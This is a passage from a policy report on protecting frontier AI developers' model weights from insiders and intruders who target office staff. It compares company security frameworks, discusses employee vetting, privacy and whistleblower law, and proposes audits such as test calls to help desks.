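| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard | Criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders | Insiders with access to systems that process weights; state programmes that single out the company | Second approver, approved devices, limits on data leaving |
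| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Not set out by type of attacker | No detailed standard yet for models with "Critical" capabilities | Least access, multi-factor login, checks on devices, outside audits |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | RAND's SL2 attackers for most dangerous capabilities; SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up AI research | At SL2, insiders | Refers to RAND's levels |

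Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security commitment in May 2025, about a week before the standard first took effect, by excluding insiders with access to systems that handle weights. This matters indirectly for office staff, because an intruder who moves from a recruiter's account to that of an engineer with such access gains the access of an insider Anthropic does not claim to stop.

OpenAI has described its controls more fully outside its framework. In 2024 it said that access to stored research weights needs approval from more than one person, and that weights can leave only by approved routes. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split sensitive projects into "tents", so that staff could discuss a project only with colleagues who had been let in. According to the report, OpenAI had also added fingerprint checks at some doors and blocked outgoing connections by default.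 Someone with access to a recruiter's chat account would learn less if tents kept researchers from discussing new methods in open channels.

Google DeepMind refers to RAND's security levels, so outsiders can look up what each level means. They can also see a gap, because SL2 has no measures against bribed or planted staff.

Outside estimates of developers' security levels are rough. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force judged that most were between SL2 and SL3. A later blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put frontier companies at about SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Anthropic's own exclusions suggest that the SL3 estimate is too high, at least for protection against insiders.

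On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He said the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The main aims were to guard the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

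This costly step is the clearest admission by a leading developer that its security was not good enough for its next model. The passage does not specify which controls would improve. Six weeks is long enough to tighten help desk checks or issue more security keys, but too short to build the isolated rooms that the SL5 draft describes.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require AI companies to have evaluators working inside them with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. These evaluators need accounts, badges and help desk support when they lose a key. An impostor could call the help desk claiming to be an evaluator, and its staff would know such a caller less well than they know a colleague.

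### The dispute over vetting and monitoring

The argument over nationality became urgent on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, Just Security reports. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Such an order affects both foreign researchers and foreign accounts clerks who use the in-house assistant.

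Supporters of strict vetting can point to North Korean workers who have taken technical jobs under stolen identities, and to CERT's older collection, in which a quarter of the business thefts benefited a foreign company or government. Opponents argue that the United States leads in AI partly because of people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated elsewhere, and warns that treating them all as suspects would push them towards competitors, including China.

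Nationality is also a poor way to find thieves. In the earlier invented example, five of a developer's 5,000 employees were thieves. If 2,000 of those employees were foreign nationals and all five thieves were among them, only one foreign employee in 400 would be a thief. In the same example, one in 57 of the people flagged by the monitoring system was a thief.

Just Security instead proposes vetting employees according to what they can access. For most employees, the developer would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would be asked about their travel to certain countries and their business or official contacts there, and the few who can move raw weights would be vetted most closely. This is fairer and cheaper than vetting everyone heavily. But if office staff can use an unreleased model through an in-house assistant, they would face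 the middle level of vetting. To avoid this, a developer would have to keep unreleased models away from its clerks, which would also protect those models from anyone who hijacked a clerk's account.

HR officers can break the law by screening applicants too cautiously. US law forbids many kinds of hiring discrimination based on citizenship, and complying with export controls does not automatically excuse it. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's finding that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

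Privacy law creates a second conflict. A California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring staff in California and Illinois as an open problem. Illinois, for example, requires consent before a company collects fingerprints.

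The right to see a report still protects honest employees, who make up nearly everyone a screening system flags. A proposal in Just Security would leave sensitive findings with the government, give the company only a recommendation, and have Congress override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs. Someone who lost a job through a mistaken recommendation would then have little to contest. Recruiters and clerks need only ordinary checks, so there is no good reason to extend this exception to them.

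Monitoring can also deter whistleblowers. Software that detects an engineer copying files for a competitor will also detect an HR officer collecting evidence for a regulator. Companies have used confidentiality rules against critics. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees who criticised it could have lost their shares.

Leopold Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI's HR department gave him a formal warning for sharing a memo that warned the board about Chinese spying, and called his worry racist. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and said the security concerns were not the reason. The accounts conflict, but the case shows that HR officers may have to judge whether a colleague is reporting a threat, leaking secrets or discriminating.

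Whistleblower law protects office staff unevenly. SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A support agent who learns that the help desk skips its identity checks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. That law may protect the agent if the company's published framework promised the checks, because SB 53 requires the company to keep such promises. RAND's SL4 includes telling all staff how to go outside the company, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved, to report suspected illegitimate access.

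### Requirements, evidence and outside checks

| Control for office staff | Evidence that it works | Where the rules call for it | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security keys for everyone | Strong | RAND from SL3, through CISA's scheme | Inspect the sign-in settings |
| Identity checks before a login reset | Cases | Absent from RAND's levels and the EU Code | Place test calls |
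| Opening strangers' files in isolation | Cases | Absent from RAND's levels and the EU Code | Send harmless test files |
| Least access | Cases | RAND from SL1, the EU Code, OpenAI's framework | Start a test intrusion from an office account |
| Background checks | Cases, with known failures | RAND from SL3, the EU Code for people near the weights, the SL5 draft for all staff | See whether the checks took place |
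| Awareness training | Randomised trials with little or no effect | RAND from SL1, the British code | Read the attendance records |

Training is the easiest of these to verify and the least effective. An auditor can confirm in minutes that every employee finished a course, but needs weeks of test calls to find out how often the help desk gives in to an impostor. Auditors who mostly read records will therefore favour developers that train a lot over those that have hardened their help desks. Background checks have a similar weakness. KnowBe4 screened the North Korean engineer it hired, so an auditor reading its records would find that the check had been done.

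Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US schemes for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that schemes work less well when leadership, compliance checks or enforcement is weak, or when requirements are unclear. For AI, they compare a mandatory government regime with a scheme for federal suppliers, an industry certificate and self-regulation. Only the mandatory regime would impose in-person inspections and government penetration tests and protect whistleblowers who report a developer. Under self-regulation, developers could still ask the government for penetration tests. The federal supplier scheme and the industry certificate would rely on outside assessors, incident reports and regular scans for software flaws. Those scans cannot detect a help desk agent who skips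 a call-back. Mitch and colleagues expect the mandatory regime to give the best security at the highest cost to industry.

Frontier developers will face some outside checks whether or not Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether these auditors will look at office security. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important area of work, while staff vetting was not in the top ten. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells audits to AI developers.

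Auditors could begin with the two gaps in the written rules, account resets and files from strangers. They could call a developer's help desk as impostors, send its recruiters harmless files that show where they were opened, and publish how many attempts succeeded without describing the method. Embedded evaluators could then test how much an intruder could reach with an ordinary employee's account, since they already have one.
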